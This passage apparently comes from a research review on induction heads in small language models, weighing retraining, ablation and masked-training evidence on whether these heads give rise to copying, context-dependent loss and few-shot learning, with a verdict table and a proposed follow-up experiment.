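They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters while ignoring or duplicating these samples, which were at most 10% of the total. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. In both cases, in-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads, which they call direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis.

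This is a good design because it makes the mechanism form both earlier and later. But as with Wang and Murfet's re-weighting, the same text may teach in-context learning directly as well as through the heads, and a control with random samples can't separate the two effects. The models are also small. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads and ablating function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in a 70-million-parameter model, and that the effects differed only in larger models. The result is therefore compatible with HAPAX if the in-context learning whose timing changed was mostly the kind that helps predict repeated text.

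Other recent work still uses "in-context learning" for different capabilities. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in several small models, measured how well they completed a copied sequence, and concluded that induction circuits are causally implicated in in-context learning. The effect was significant in three models but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, and ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. The test measured only copying, so even a much larger effect would not have been evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

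### A verdict for each capability

The table separates the capabilities, and splits few-shot tasks by whether the model can find the answer in the prompt.

| Capability | Does the finished model use induction heads for it? | What happens when training changes? | Did induction heads give rise to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying repeated tokens | Yes, and for nonsense text it depends on them | With the reward for copying removed, few strong heads form and copying is poor | Yes |
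| Loss that falls with context | Yes in small models, less clearly in large ones | An architecture that favours the heads brings the jump forward | Yes for the sudden early jump, uncertain for the rest |
| Few-shot tasks, answer in the prompt | Probably, together with other heads | Masking lowers accuracy on nearly all of the tasks | Probably in part |
| Few-shot tasks, answer not in the prompt | Little, in models above 1 billion parameters | Masked models learn them at about the normal time | Probably not, though a small amount of induction may be needed |

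The first verdict is the most secure, partly because researchers define induction heads by their copying. It applies to the kind of mechanism, not to any particular head. It also fits Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, Wang and Murfet's re-weighting of repeated text, and Aoyama and colleagues' finding that the amount of repetition in the data predicts whether the heads form.

If in-context learning means loss that falls with context, HAPAX mainly shows what the token-loss difference measures. The masked model would do badly on repeated pairs whatever heads it had, because it lacked training on them. But Şahin and colleagues also calculated the measure using only positions where copying could not have given the right token. The normal model then showed no sudden jump, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the masked model's. The jump that Olsson and colleagues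 found in 2022 therefore came mostly from learning to copy. The evidence that induction heads did the copying comes from the altered architecture and the ablations in small models. It is still unknown what share of the measure induction heads account for in a large finished model.

For few-shot tasks, the result depends on whether the answer appears in the prompt. When a model had to choose the first of three items in a list, the masked model scored 19.1% and the normal one 94.9%. Tasks like this depend on copying, so a model that has learned to avoid repetition will also do badly on them for that reason. For abstractive tasks, where the answer isn't in the prompt, function vector heads still formed in the masked model, and ablating them still affected performance. This counts against the strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture, in which a model has to develop a full set of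 induction heads before it can develop function vector heads. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which some heads in a normal run go through an induction stage that the model could have done without.

It is still unclear whether a small amount of induction is enough to start abstractive learning, much as BERT seemed to need only a certain amount of syntactic attention before it could learn grammar. An experiment could test this by ignoring the loss wherever the current token has appeared before, whether copying would have been right or wrong, so that training neither rewards nor punishes copying. This would exclude a large share of the training text from the loss, so the experiment would need a control that ignores the loss on as many randomly chosen tokens and trains long enough to learn the abstractive tasks.
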